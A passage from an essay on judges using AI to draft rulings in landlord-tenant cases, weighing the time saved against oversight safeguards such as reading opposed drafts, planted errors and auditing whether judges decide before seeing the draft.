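| Confirm that the ruling answers each of the landlord's points | 10 | None |
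| Read an opposed draft | 10 | None |
| Deal with a planted error in one draft out of 20 | 1 | None |

All five safeguards together take 36 minutes and leave a saving of 14 minutes. In a routine case, the judge could skip the opposed draft and the planted errors and still save 25 minutes overall. The objection is therefore too strong for a judge who uses AI only to write, although a careful judge does save much less than a court's headline figures suggest.

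The objection holds when AI replaces the reading. In this example, a judge who reads a 15-minute summary instead of the file appears to save another 75 minutes, but if she then checks the summary against the file, she spends 15 minutes more than if she had read only the file. Links, warnings and a second clerk don't change this unless someone else reads the file. A court that wants to save the 75 minutes has to accept that it will miss some omissions, though it could estimate how many by auditing a sample.

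Some safeguards may improve the ruling enough to be worth using even if they save no time. For example, a judge who checks each of the landlord's points may find one she would have forgotten if she had written the ruling herself.

The more serious problem is whether judges would keep using the safeguards. A step that takes five minutes in every case and prevents an error in one case out of 50 will seem useless in the other 49. People in the meal experiment disliked the most effective designs after a single session, and a judge with a full calendar has more reason to skip them. Green proposes that courts show their oversight works before adopting a tool, but a trial lasting a few weeks can't show whether judges will still follow the steps two years later.

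Software could make judges decide first by keeping the draft closed until they record a conclusion. A judge could get around this by typing "for the tenant" without reading the file, or by opening another AI tool on her phone. Auditing the recorded conclusions would offer some protection. Judges who really decide first should disagree with the drafts now and then, especially on amounts, so an auditor should look more closely at a judge whose first figure matched the draft's in 200 cases out of 200.
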